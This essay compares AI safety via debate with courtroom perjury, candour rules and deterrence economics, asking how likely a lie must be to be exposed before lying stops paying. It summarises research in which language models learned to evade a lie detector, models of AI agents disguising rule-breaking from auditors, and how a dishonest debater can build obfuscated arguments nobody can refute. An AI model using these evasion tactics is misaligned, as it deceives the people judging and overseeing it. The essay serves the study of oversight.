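# Does exposing lies deter dishonesty in courtroom advocacy and AI debate?

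## The claim that a refuted lie loses, and its courtroom counterpart

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue about a question before a weaker judge, usually a human, and training rewards the one the judge picks as the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. They hoped that a system that lies would face an opponent able to expose the lie, would lose the round, and would learn over many rounds that lying makes it lose.

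Courts have relied on a similar threat for centuries. Witnesses swear to tell the truth, the other side's lawyer questions them, and those who knowingly lie about something that matters to the case commit perjury, which is a crime. Irving and colleagues also compared debate to the courtroom, and thought that knowing when legal argument reaches the truth and when it fails would help people design better debates.

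Here, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false but presents as true, so someone who misremembers is not lying. In the example used for both courtrooms and AI debate, a van hits a cyclist at a junction, and someone claims the light facing the van was green when it was red.

### The debate game

The basic game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the question: what colour was the light when the van crossed the line?
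2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. Suppose that Alice answers "red" and Bob answers "green".
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

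The debaters train by self-play, as Go programs do, with copies of one model playing each other repeatedly. This keeps the sides about equally strong, which matters because a much stronger Bob might tell lies that Alice cannot refute. After training, users can take the answer from step 2 and skip the argument.

The whole proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical matter. Even if it is true, they only hope that the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that ordinary training will find something close to that strategy, and that debate will not make the systems much weaker than unrestricted ones.

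One reason the claim might be true is that a lie needs further lies to support it. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of a debater who calls a photographed cat a dog. The debater must then explain away the cat's green eye as a blade of grass, and then explain why there is no other grass around it. Bob has the same problem at the junction. If the van had a green light, the cross street had a red one, so he must explain why the camera shows cars moving along the cross street.

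The other reason is that an opponent can narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it. Suppose the argument depends on the signal controller, a machine that runs a fixed program, and the judge can check one step of that program but not a million. Bob states what the controller showed after a million steps and what it showed halfway. If his final state is false, at least one half contains an error. Alice says which half, Bob has to state what the controller showed at the midpoint of that half, and they keep halving. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks it.

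Irving and colleagues use this procedure for counting prime numbers and for simulations, and they prove a general version. With perfect play, debate lets a judge with modest computing time settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. They present the theorem only as an analogy for human judges. The halving trick fails for random processes, because a liar can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely.

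Refuting a lie also requires evidence that can be shown. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. Similarly, if the junction had no camera, controller log or bystanders, Alice could be honest about the traffic light and still have no refutation to offer.

### One exposed flaw is enough

In competitive debating, judges penalise a speaker who leaves an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues instead want Alice to win if she shows a flaw in just one of Bob's arguments, however many he made. If he cites the skid marks, the pedestrian signal and the driver's statement, she can attack the weakest and ignore the other two. Without this rule, Bob could protect a false claim by making more arguments than Alice could answer in a short debate.

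*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a later, more formal protocol that includes the rule that a refuted lie loses, and credits it to Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024). One AI system makes a series of small claims about a computation. After each claim, the other system, acting as cross-examiner, either lets the debate continue or stops it by calling the claim inaccurate. The judge then checks only that claim and awards the entire debate to whichever side was right about it, so a false accusation loses the debate just as a challenged false claim does. If the cross-examiner never objects, the judge decides based on the final output of the computation as the debaters reported it.

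Human judges may find it hard to apply the rule that a refuted lie loses. Irving and colleagues imagine Bob making one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. Alice proves the weaker one misleading, but the judge is still tempted to believe the other. Another problem arises when many weak clues are persuasive only together, because showing that one clue is weak doesn't refute the case they jointly support. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They wanted experiments before trusting this remedy.

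The rule applies to flaws, so an honest mistake can lose the round as surely as a lie. A second rule comes closer to punishing dishonesty itself, because the judge may be told to punish misleading conduct that the other debater reveals, even if the original question then goes unanswered. Suppose Bob shows the judge a genuine camera frame with a green light in it, taken ten seconds before the van arrived, and Alice points out the time stamp. The judge can then mark Bob down for misleading conduct, whatever the judge thinks about the light. But if Alice misses the time stamp, the judge can't punish Bob under this rule, because it covers only what she reveals.

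### Oath, cross-examination and the advocate's duties

In *California v. Green* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court listed three protections that come from making a witness testify in person. The witness speaks under oath and can be punished for perjury. The witness must submit to cross-examination by the opposing side. The jury can also watch the witness's manner while deciding what to believe.

A prosecutor must prove every element of perjury. Under the general federal statute in the United States Code's chapter on *Perjury* (2024), a person who has taken an oath before a competent tribunal or officer must wilfully state something material that they do not believe to be true. The maximum sentence is five years. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dunnigan* (1993) describes the offence as false testimony on a material matter, given with intent to testify falsely, and excludes confusion,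 mistake and faulty memory. A van driver who swears that the light was green commits perjury if he remembers it as red and the colour matters to the case, but not if the low sun fooled him. A lie about what was on the radio is probably not material.

Countries differ in how easily a proven lie becomes a perjury conviction. In American perjury trials the jury decides whether a statement was material, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Perjury—Testimony*, while in England the judge decides it as a question of law. England's *Perjury Act 1911* sets a higher maximum sentence, seven years, but bars any conviction that rests solely on one witness's evidence that the statement was false. If only the cyclist saw the light, a court might believe her and find against the driver, yet have no basis for convicting him of perjury. A second American statute, on false declarations in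 court, requires no particular number of witnesses. If someone has sworn to two irreconcilable stories, it also lets prosecutors bring a charge without proving which one was false, although a defendant who believed each story when telling it has a defence.

Lawyers have a separate duty, usually called candour toward the tribunal. The Missouri Supreme Court's *Candor Toward the Tribunal* (1985), which follows the American Bar Association's model rule, is typical. Lawyers should present the client's case persuasively and need not vouch for the evidence, but they must not knowingly make a false statement to the court or offer evidence they know is false. A lawyer who reasonably believes, but does not know, that the driver's story is false may still put the driver on the stand. If the lawyer later comes to know that the testimony was a lie, the lawyer must press the client to correct it and,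 if nothing else will repair the damage, tell the court. The court may then inform the jury, order a new trial, or do "perhaps nothing".

English barristers follow a slightly different rule. Suppose the driver admits to his barrister that he ran the red light, and then pleads not guilty. Under the Bar Standards Board's *Code of Conduct*, the barrister may ask the cyclist whether the sun was in her eyes and may tell the jury that the prosecution has not made them sure of guilt. The barrister may not suggest that the light was green, or call the driver to say so. The barrister also may not reveal the confession without the driver's consent. If silence would mislead the court and the driver will not agree to disclosure, the barrister must stop representing him.

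### Where the comparison breaks

The largest difference between AI debate and a trial is who picks the answer. In free-choice debate, which Irving and colleagues describe under the heading "No one is forced to lie", both debaters may say "red", and neither earns a reward for defending "green" unless "green" can win. A trial is an assigned-side debate, so the driver's lawyer cannot adopt the cyclist's account merely because it is better.

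Experiments often assign sides too, which makes them more like trials than like the original proposal. Irving and colleagues did so in a small image-recognition test, reasoning that if an honest debater beats every liar, a debater trained to play well would become honest. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) comes even closer to a prosecution, with one AI system accusing the culprit in a detective story, another accusing an innocent suspect, and both instructed not to invent facts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) mentions one intermediate design, a 2024 format called "open debate" in which one debater chooses its position and the other must oppose it.

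Whether debaters are assigned sides or choose them affects what a result means. If a debater assigned to lie wins one debate in five, some lies succeed, but a debater free to choose would do better by telling the truth, unless it can predict which lies will work. Assigning sides also makes it less clear what counts as a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) objects that defending a false proposition is lying only if the debater believes it to be false, and a model ordered to argue for "green" may not believe that "green" is false.

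A debater also makes its own claims, whereas an advocate mostly presents what other people say. In the game, Bob invents the claim, makes it and loses because of it. In court, those roles can be split among three people. If the driver's passenger swears that the light was green, the passenger risks prosecution, the driver stands to win the case, and the lawyer who called the passenger has done nothing wrong unless the lawyer knew the story was false. Threatening one of them with a penalty may therefore do little to deter the others.

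In AI debate, a debater that abandons its opening answer halfway through loses. The American statute on false declarations is more lenient. A witness who admits the falsehood in the same proceeding cannot be prosecuted under it if the lie has not yet substantially affected the proceeding or if it has not yet become obvious that the lie will be exposed. This gives a lying witness a reason to admit the lie early, whereas a lying debater has no such reason and may as well continue in the hope that its opponent makes a mistake.

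### From a lie to deterrence

Refuting a lie is only part of deterring one. Somebody has to notice the lie, be able to show that it is false, and convince the judge. The liar must then end up worse off for having lied, and must have expected this when deciding whether to lie.

On trial for conspiracy to distribute cocaine, Sharon Dunnigan denied under oath ever having possessed or distributed the drug, although five prosecution witnesses had testified to her part in the trade. On cross-examination she also denied selling crack to a man named Edward Dickerson. The prosecution then called Dickerson, who described a purchase that the police had monitored. The jury convicted her. The trial judge found that she had lied about material matters and raised her offence level from 22 to 24, and she received 51 months in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the increase and wrote that such increases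 deter false testimony in much the same way as a separate perjury prosecution. The Court did not measure this effect, and the existing penalties for perjury had not stopped Dunnigan from lying.

The sequence can fail much earlier. The cyclist's lawyer may never learn that the junction had a camera, or may be sure that the driver is lying but have no way to show it. In *California v. Green*, the chief witness, a 16-year-old named Melvin Porter, had named his marijuana supplier at an earlier hearing. At trial he said that he had been on LSD when he got the marijuana and could not tell fact from fantasy. That may have been true, but cross-examination can do little to test a witness who claims not to remember.

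The judge must also accept the refutation. Irving and colleagues worry about a judge who already believes the false statement, because people tend to judge an argument by whether they like its conclusion. For example, a judge who is sure that van drivers are careful may respond to Alice's footage by questioning whether the camera's clock was right.

The exposure chance, *p*, is the probability that someone notices a lie, shows that it is a lie, and gets the judge to accept this. If each step has a four-in-five chance of happening once the one before it has, *p* is only about one half. How high *p* must be to make lying not worthwhile depends partly on the penalty, *F*, which is whatever the liar loses beyond the case or round. In the basic debate game, *F* is zero because Bob loses only the round. A perjurer can go to prison, but only if somebody prosecutes or a sentencing judge takes the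 lie into account.

A witness can weigh the risk of prison without ever having been caught, but a trained model need not weigh risks at all. Training makes lying rarer if lies have received less reward than honest answers, which requires that the model sometimes lies during training and that its opponent catches it. Irving and colleagues describe how this success could undo itself. Once both debaters have learned to be honest, there are no lies left to catch, and they lose the ability to point them out. If one of them then tries lying again, it wins for a while.

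## How likely exposure must be before lying stops paying

A driver deciding whether to swear that the light was green faces the kind of choice that the economist Gary Becker analysed in his essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to benefit more from it than from any other use of their time. The expected benefit depends on the chance of conviction and on the punishment, which he converted into money so that he could subtract it from the proceeds. He thought that offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

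### The break-even exposure chance

The same reasoning applies to one debate round or court case if winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. The result depends on four numbers.

- *h* is the speaker's chance of winning honestly.
- *w* is the chance of winning with a lie that nobody exposes.
- *p* is the exposure chance.
- *F* is the penalty beyond the round, counted in wins, so *F* = 4 means that an exposed liar loses as much as four wins are worth.

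An honest speaker can expect *h*. A liar escapes exposure with probability 1 − *p* and then wins with probability *w*. Otherwise the liar loses the round and pays *F* as well. Lying therefore pays when

(1 − *p*)*w* − *pF* > *h*

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *w* − *h* > *p*(*w* + *F*), so the lowest exposure chance that takes the profit out of lying is

minimum *p* = (*w* − *h*) / (*w* + *F*)

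The top of the fraction is what the lie adds to the speaker's chances if it survives. The bottom is the difference that exposure makes to a liar. If an unexposed lie wins nine times in ten (*w* = 0.9), the formula gives these results:

| Chance of winning honestly (*h*) | Extra penalty (*F*) | Minimum *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.16 |

A driver who ran the red light has perhaps a 0.1 chance of winning if he tells the truth (*h*). He has little to lose by lying, so lying improves his chances unless the other side can expose him about nine times in ten. If he had no chance of winning honestly, only certain exposure would remove his reason to lie. The threat of losing the round is therefore weakest for the speakers with the most reason to lie.

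The minimum chance of exposure also depends on whether debaters choose their own answers. If Bob can choose, he should win about half the time by being honest against an equally strong opponent, so a 0.44 chance of exposure is enough to keep him honest. If he is assigned "green" when the light was red, he will rarely win with true statements, and the minimum rises towards 0.89.

In the formula, an exposed liar loses the round. Suppose the judge instead strikes out the lie and decides the case on the rest. An exposed liar then still wins with probability *h*, just as if he had been honest. With *F* = 0, lying is worthwhile at any exposure chance below 1, because the liar risks nothing by trying. Under a forfeiture rule, one proven lie loses the whole case or round whatever the merits of the rest, so the liar no longer has this fallback.

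*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives a similar condition for AI systems. In its model, an AI agent proposes an action that breaks the rules and decides whether to disguise it in its report to an auditor. The agent gains *V* if the disguise works and loses *L* if the auditor detects it. When honest and misleading reports take equal effort, the chance of detection must be at least *V*/(*V* + *L*), which is the formula above with *h* set to zero. If the gain and the loss are equal, the auditor has to catch at least half of the disguised reports.

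*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's reasoning to language models. The paper defines a model as having an incentive to do something only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, so the formula describes which behaviour training will reinforce, on average.

### Why the exposure chance is low, and what that does to the penalty

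Suppose Alice notices 60% of Bob's lies, can show that half of those are false, and persuades the judge in 70% of the cases where she can show this. Then *p* is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.21. Of the three speakers in the table, only the one facing *F* = 4 would do better by being honest.

Improving only one step has a limited effect. If Alice noticed every lie, *p* would still be only 0.35, because she would have nothing to show the judge for half of them. For *p* to reach 0.89, each of the three steps would have to succeed about 96% of the time.

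The alternative is to raise the penalty. For a given *p*, lying breaks even when the penalty is (*w* − *h*)/*p* − *w*. At *p* = 0.21, that is equivalent to losing about 1 win for a speaker with an even chance of winning honestly and 2.9 wins for one with a chance of 0.1. If *p* falls to 0.02, the second speaker's break-even penalty rises to 39 wins. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise shows that the penalty needed to deter AI agents from misreporting to an insurer grows without limit as detection becomes rare. The insurer must then verify more or accept that no financial penalty will remove the remaining risk.

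Becker saw that a government might still prefer rare, heavy punishment because catching people costs money, and an offender who cares only about the average outcome is equally deterred by half the chance of twice the punishment. The cheapest policy would then be to convict very few people and punish them severely, and Becker thought that English-speaking countries had leaned that way in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Raising the punishment, *F*, can also lower the chance of conviction, *p*, because judges and juries may refuse to convict. A jury that thinks ten years is too much for a lie about a traffic light may decide that the driver was only confused.

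Rare penalties work even less well on trained models. At *p* = 0.02, a model has to lie about fifty times, on average, to be penalized once, and training rewards the lies that are not exposed.

The formula also assumes that every lie is equally likely to be exposed, but a speaker can choose which lie to tell. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained language models using scores that depended partly on a lie detector. An undetected lie earned 2, the truth earned 1 and a detected lie earned −1, so lying should have scored worse than honesty on average once the detector caught more than a third of the lies. Under one training method, however, more than 85% of the models' answers were lies whenever the detector caught fewer than about three-quarters of the lies in the original data. This method let a model try several answers to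 each question and learn which ones scored well, so the model could find the kinds of lie that the detector missed. Another method, which learned only from a fixed set of paired answers, kept lying below 25% with realistic detectors.

So *p* has to be the probability of exposing the lie the speaker would actually tell, which may be much harder to expose than the average one. The comparison with debate is imperfect because Cundy and Gleave's detector did not improve during training, while a debating opponent would.

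### Asking witnesses to post a bond

Cooter and Emons (2000) argue in *Truth-Bonding and Other Truth-Revealing Mechanisms for Courts* that the penalty for perjury is poorly designed. It hardly depends on how much the witness stood to gain by lying or how likely they were to get away with it. Prosecutors must also prove intent, which is so difficult that they seldom bring a case. Witnesses who want to slant their evidence can further lower their risk of punishment by claiming to be unsure.

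Cooter, a law professor, and Emons, an economist, propose "truth-bonding", in which a witness backs testimony with a sum of money and forfeits it if later evidence contradicts the testimony, even if nobody proves that the witness lied. The bond is set high enough that the witness can expect to lose at least as much from a slanted statement as they would gain, and it is larger for a witness who claims to be certain.

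Cooter and Emons give the example of a mother who has had relationships with a rich man and a poor man and must testify which one is her child's father. Suppose she thinks it was the poor man but isn't sure. The table combines her story with the payoffs and bonds from their worked example. Later evidence will contradict her two times in three if she names the rich man, and one time in three if she names the poor man, since her honest belief may be mistaken.

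| Her testimony | Gain from testifying | Bond | Expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain it was the rich man | 17 | 33 | 22 | −5 |
| Certain it was the poor man | 11 | 18 | 6 | 5 |
| Rich man, but unsure | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Poor man, but unsure (the truth) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Without bonds, she would do best to swear that she was certain it was the rich man. With bonds, that statement leaves her worse off than not testifying. Telling the truth is only as good for her as her two remaining options, but Cooter and Emons note that somewhat larger sanctions would make it her single best choice.

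The obvious objection is that the scheme punishes honest mistakes. Suppose the mother sincerely thinks it was the rich man, again without being sure, and says so. She posts a bond of 3 and loses it one time in three, though she would not be guilty of perjury because she said what she believed.

Cooter and Emons answer that bonds of the right size never make testifying a losing choice for a witness like her. On their numbers, she gains 7 and loses 1 on average, so testifying leaves her 6 better off. They would set a neutral witness's penalty for a mistake at zero, because someone like a pedestrian who sees two strangers' cars collide gains nothing from testifying.

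This answers the worry about frightening witnesses away better than it answers the worry about fairness. The mother who forfeits her 3 did nothing wrong, and if she dislikes risk she may prefer not to testify, even at favourable odds. The bond also separates liars from honest witnesses only because later evidence contradicts liars more often. If it contradicted honest witnesses as often as liars, naming the rich man would cost an honest mother as much as a lying one.

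Some witnesses prefer lying to silence, and silence to telling the truth. Under truth-bonding, they do not testify unless the court can compel them. Cooter and Emons accept that courts will hear less testimony in exchange for being able to believe more of it.

The two sides would negotiate the size of a witness's bond. The opposing side would request the bond and pay a fair price for it, equal to the average amount it would expect to collect if the testimony were honest. That payment would go to the court, because paying it to the witness would cancel the deterrent. The witness could refuse the bond, but if the request was reasonable, the court would give the testimony less weight. Often the prospect of such a request would be enough to keep the witness honest, and no money would change hands.

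The scheme has gaps, most of which Cooter and Emons point out. A witness can keep quiet about the camera at the junction if nobody asks about it. The driver could promise to repay his passenger's bond, so Cooter and Emons suggest treating such a promise as the crime of procuring perjury. If the court's own finding decides who forfeits a bond, a witness with modest credentials may be afraid to contradict an eminent one. The simple version also fails for the driver himself, because if he has to say "red", he would rather sound unsure than certain.

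### When the opponent decides whether to check

So far *p* has been a fixed number. In a debate or a trial, it depends partly on whether the opponent looks for lies, which takes time, money or speaking turns. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

Suppose checking always reveals a lie if there is one. Alice loses *c* each time she checks and gains *g* each time she catches a lie. If Bob lies more often than *c*/*g*, she gains more than she loses on average by checking, so she should always check, and then Bob should stop lying. If he lies less often than *c*/*g*, she should stop checking, and then he can lie safely. In the only stable outcome, Bob lies at the rate *c*/*g* and Alice checks just often enough to make lying and honesty equally good for him, so neither has a reason to change. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut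 and Junker, 2009) compares the two players to a penalty taker and a goalkeeper, each of whom has to stay unpredictable.

Bob's penalty, *F*, does not appear in *c*/*g*. If *F* rises, Alice can keep him indifferent with fewer checks, so she checks less and he lies as often as before. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) argued that the same is true of crime in general. In equilibrium, changing the penalty changes how often the police enforce the law, but not how often people commit crimes. He called the opposite assumption the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". It treats the risk of being caught speeding as a given probability, like the chance of rain, even though police officers also make choices.

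The effect is large in the traffic-light example. Suppose *w* is 0.9, *h* is 0.1, and checking reduces Alice's payoff by a tenth of a win. When she catches a lie, she wins a round she would otherwise lose nine times in ten, so *g* is 0.9 and Bob lies in one round out of nine. The table shows the results over 1,000 rounds.

| Penalty | Rounds Alice checks | Rounds in which Bob lies | Lies that escape |
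|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = 0 | 889 | 111 | 12 |
| *F* = 4, paid to the state | 163 | 111 | 93 |
| *F* = 4, paid to Alice | 163 | 20 | 17 |

If Bob must pay a heavier penalty to the state, he lies just as often, but more than seven times as many of his lies go undetected. Even with no extra penalty, Bob still lies sometimes, because Alice will not pay to check an opponent who never lies.

Tsebelis's argument drew many replies. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that his main criticism of policy analysis still held after them. But Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that his result fails if the policy-maker moves first. When both sides choose at the same time, it holds only if they pick from a few separate options and the change in payoffs is small enough.

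Moving first matters a great deal in AI training. If a developer pays for the checks, can commit to a fixed rate, and sets *F* at 4, checking 17% of rounds makes every lie a losing choice. The developer keeps checking at that rate even after the lies stop, which Alice would not do. Tsebelis (1993) defended the original conclusion in *Penalty and Crime* with two further models, one in which each side is unsure of the other's payoffs and one in which they have more options.

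Another criticism of the equilibrium is that once Bob lies at exactly *c*/*g*, Alice does equally well whether she checks or not, so it is hard to see why she would stick to 163 checks in 1,000. Chiarini and Marzano (2016) make this criticism in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* They suggest that each side acts on small private considerations, such as how busy an inspector is that week, which look random from outside. This makes the behaviour more plausible, but as the private considerations become very small, the rates of lying and checking return to their original equilibrium values.

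Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction on 196 people in Leipzig. In each of 30 periods, some participants could steal from one another, and each had an inspector who could spend 5 points to check on them. A thief gained 5 points from a theft, and an inspector gained 10 for catching a thief. Thieves who were caught lost 6 points in half of the periods and 25 in the other half. In theory, people should have stolen half of the time under both penalties, and inspectors should have checked 83% of the time under the low penalty and 20% under the high one.

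Inspections fell when the penalty rose, but by less than the theory predicted, and theft fell too. Inspectors still checked too often for stealing to be profitable. Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment deters because people are not perfectly strategic. This gives some reason to expect punishment to deter lying in court, but less reason to expect it in AI debate, where training is meant to make both sides more strategic. The experiment also involved theft, and inspectors could always establish what had happened, which is often impossible with lies.

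### Paying the penalty to the opponent

Tsebelis's result depends on the penalty not affecting the checker's payoff, but a tax authority collects the fine. In a game that Chiarini and Marzano take from earlier work, an evader who is caught pays the authority the tax owed plus a fine. People evade at a rate equal to the cost of an inspection divided by the total the authority collects from a caught evader. A heavier fine reduces evasion because it makes inspections more worthwhile. If the tax is 10 and an inspection costs 2, the evasion rate is 20% without a fine and 10% with a fine equal to the tax.

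The last row of the traffic-light table shows the same effect. When Alice receives the penalty, catching a lie gains her 4.9 instead of 0.9, and Bob's lying falls from one round in nine to one in forty-nine. The AI debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed is zero-sum, so an extra penalty for exposed lies would automatically go to Alice. In court, the cyclist receives nothing if the driver goes to prison for perjury, but under truth-bonding the opposing side would collect the forfeited bond and so have a reason to look for the camera footage.

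Alice also gains if she can make an honest Bob look like a liar. One remedy is to punish false accusations, as the later debate protocol does by making the accuser lose. But this discourages checking if the accuser can't be sure beforehand that the other side lied. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, an AI "solver" gives answers and an "auditor" decides whether to challenge them. If the auditor loses *a* for a false accusation, the rate of bad answers settles at (*c* + *a*)/(*g* + *a*). With the traffic-light numbers, and *a* = 0.9 because a false accusation loses Alice a round she would probably have won, Bob's lying rises from one round in nine to five in nine. If Alice can check privately before accusing him, she never makes a false accusation, so the penalty doesn't increase his lying.

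Such payments work only if the judge is accurate enough. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) considers an AI agent, a monitor that criticises its work, and a verifier that rewards the monitor for accurate criticism. The agent stays honest only if the expected penalty from criticisms the verifier upholds exceeds what it gains by deceiving. The verifier's errors must also stay below half the reward at stake for the monitor, or the monitor may do better by reporting falsely.

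Rewarding the checker can backfire in other ways. In *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, Andreozzi (2004) analysed an inspection game in which the inspector commits to a strategy first, and found that stronger rewards for enforcement led to more offences. A designer therefore needs to know who moves first before deciding whom to reward.

AI systems in training may not settle at any of these rates. Agarwal and colleagues show that their equilibrium is generally unstable, so training can go in cycles in which the solver improves, the auditor stops checking, and the solver gets worse again. They therefore changed the rewards during training. Their solver was a language model that could write a program or decline to answer, and their auditor could propose a test that it predicted the program would fail. After each stage, a controller measured the pair's performance and picked one of eight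 sets of rewards for the next stage.

With changing rewards, the share of wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% during training, while with fixed rewards it stayed at about 60%. These were single training runs, and a wrong program may be a mistake rather than a lie. Running the program also settled whether it was correct, so exposing an error didn't require persuading a judge. On a separate set of 400 programming tasks, the solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong answers to 57%, compared with 84% for one trained on a simple fixed reward, but it declined to answer much more often and solved fewer tasks.

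## Why some falsehoods cost less to make than to refute

Halving a dispute, as Alice did with the signal controller, makes some lies easy to refute. Irving and colleagues apply the method to prime numbers, which are numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Suppose Bob claims there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18, and the judge has time to test only one number. Alice asks how many of his 19 are below 32. Bob correctly says 11, which commits him to 8 primes from 32 to 63. Alice disputes this count, and they keep halving the range until one number is left for the judge to test.

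| Range in dispute | Bob's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | 19 | 18 |
| 32 to 63 | 8 | 7 |
| 48 to 63 | 4 | 3 |
| 56 to 63 | 3 | 2 |
| 60 to 63 | 2 | 1 |
| 62 to 63 | 1 | 0 |
| 63 | 1 | 0 |

Bob now has to say that 63 is prime, and the judge refutes this by dividing 63 by 7. Bob could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but at every split it would still have been in one half or the other. Doubling the range adds only one split, so refuting a false count of the primes below a trillion takes about 40 splits.

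This works because Alice always knows which half is false. Irving and colleagues assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so she can count the primes in any range herself. Suppose instead that she has only looked up the correct total. She knows that Bob is wrong but has to guess which half is false at each split, with an even chance of being right. She would reach the false prime one time in 64, or about one time in a trillion for the larger count, while Bob's lie would take him no more work than before.

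### An error that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem while testing debate on people, as they report in *Debate update* (2020). Their debaters argued about physics questions before judges who had passed a test of careful reasoning but had got at least one easier physics problem wrong. The researchers fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often build a long argument whose conclusion both sides knew was false, though neither could find the faulty step. The researchers called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

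Bob can build such an argument without knowing where its error is. He starts from the answer he has to defend and looks for a related claim that, if his answer is wrong, is about as likely to be true as false. Suppose both debaters know that the light was red, but Bob has to defend "green". He makes two claims:

1. The clock on the cyclist's phone was running fast.
2. If the clock was running fast, the light was green.

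Neither debater knows whether the clock was fast. If it was, the second claim is false, and if it wasn't, the first is. Alice therefore knows that one of them is false but has no idea which. Bob can then defend each claim with two more of the same kind, which gives him four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds, he has 1,024 claims.

A judge who checks ten random steps of a 1,000-step argument with one error has a 1% chance of finding the error. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance. A 1% chance of exposure is far too low to deter lying when the liar's only penalty is losing the round.

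Strictly speaking, only Bob's conclusion is a lie. He thinks each step is 99.9% likely to be true, so he can sincerely defend any step Alice picks.

Alice's obvious reply is that there must be an error somewhere, but Bob can say the same about an honest argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number published as a challenge to codebreakers. Mathematicians know that it is a product of smaller primes, but nobody has published them. Alice is asked whether it has any such factors. She runs a standard test, which shows that it does, and proves that the test is reliable by arguing that a lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test works. Bob picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. He chooses X so that a factor is about as likely to be below it as above it.

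Alice can't say which of Bob's claims is false, because finding the false one would bring her closer to factoring the number. She can only say that her own proof is sound, so one of his claims must be wrong. Bob replies that his argument is sound, so her lemma or her use of it must be wrong. If the judge checks individual steps, he finds that all of Alice's and almost all of Bob's are correct.

Barnes and Christiano call this example simplistic and doubt that it would defeat a real debate. Alice could explain that factoring is notoriously hard while errors in a short proof are fairly easy to find, so Bob's failure to find one counts in her favour. They saw no such way to tell the arguments apart in the physics debates. They mapped out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 questions with less than half of it filled in. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest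 debater on a single question, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

A judge who distrusted every long argument that depends on all of its steps would stop Bob, but would also defeat honest debaters who have no shorter argument. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often right to be 90% confident of something even when they can't write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An experienced crash investigator might know from the skid marks that the van never braked, mainly from having seen hundreds of other skid marks.

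### Writing out every step

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs. One partial solution is to make Bob write out his whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses this approach in the protocol mentioned earlier, where the judge checks only the step that the opponent challenges.

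They use the example of a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Under their rules, the number of passages a person has to read does not grow with the contract's length. The honest debater needs only slightly more computing than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

In the 1,000-step argument, Alice would read every step and show the judge the bad one. If she can recognise it, the chance of exposure rises from 1% to nearly 100%, even though the judge does a tenth of the work. Bob could not write out his argument about RSA-2048 in full, because showing that there is no factor below X would mean listing more divisions than any computer could carry out.

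The method therefore works only when an argument is short enough to write out and a person could check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do when an AI system reaches a conclusion through a computation that has no such written record. Barnes and Christiano had already pointed out that debaters who can write out everything hardly need a complicated debate, because both could submit complete proofs for a model trained to imitate a human checker to read.

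Some steps are also matters of opinion. Suppose an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because it considers the method flawed. Under a second version of the protocol, the system must state how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If its opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the system wins if roughly three-quarters of them agree.

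This version works only if small errors in such percentages cannot overturn the conclusion. For example, a few wrong entries barely change the average answer to a survey, but a single wrong entry changes whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even.

### Making the liar find the error

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a protocol for arguments too long to write out. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits that subclaim next.

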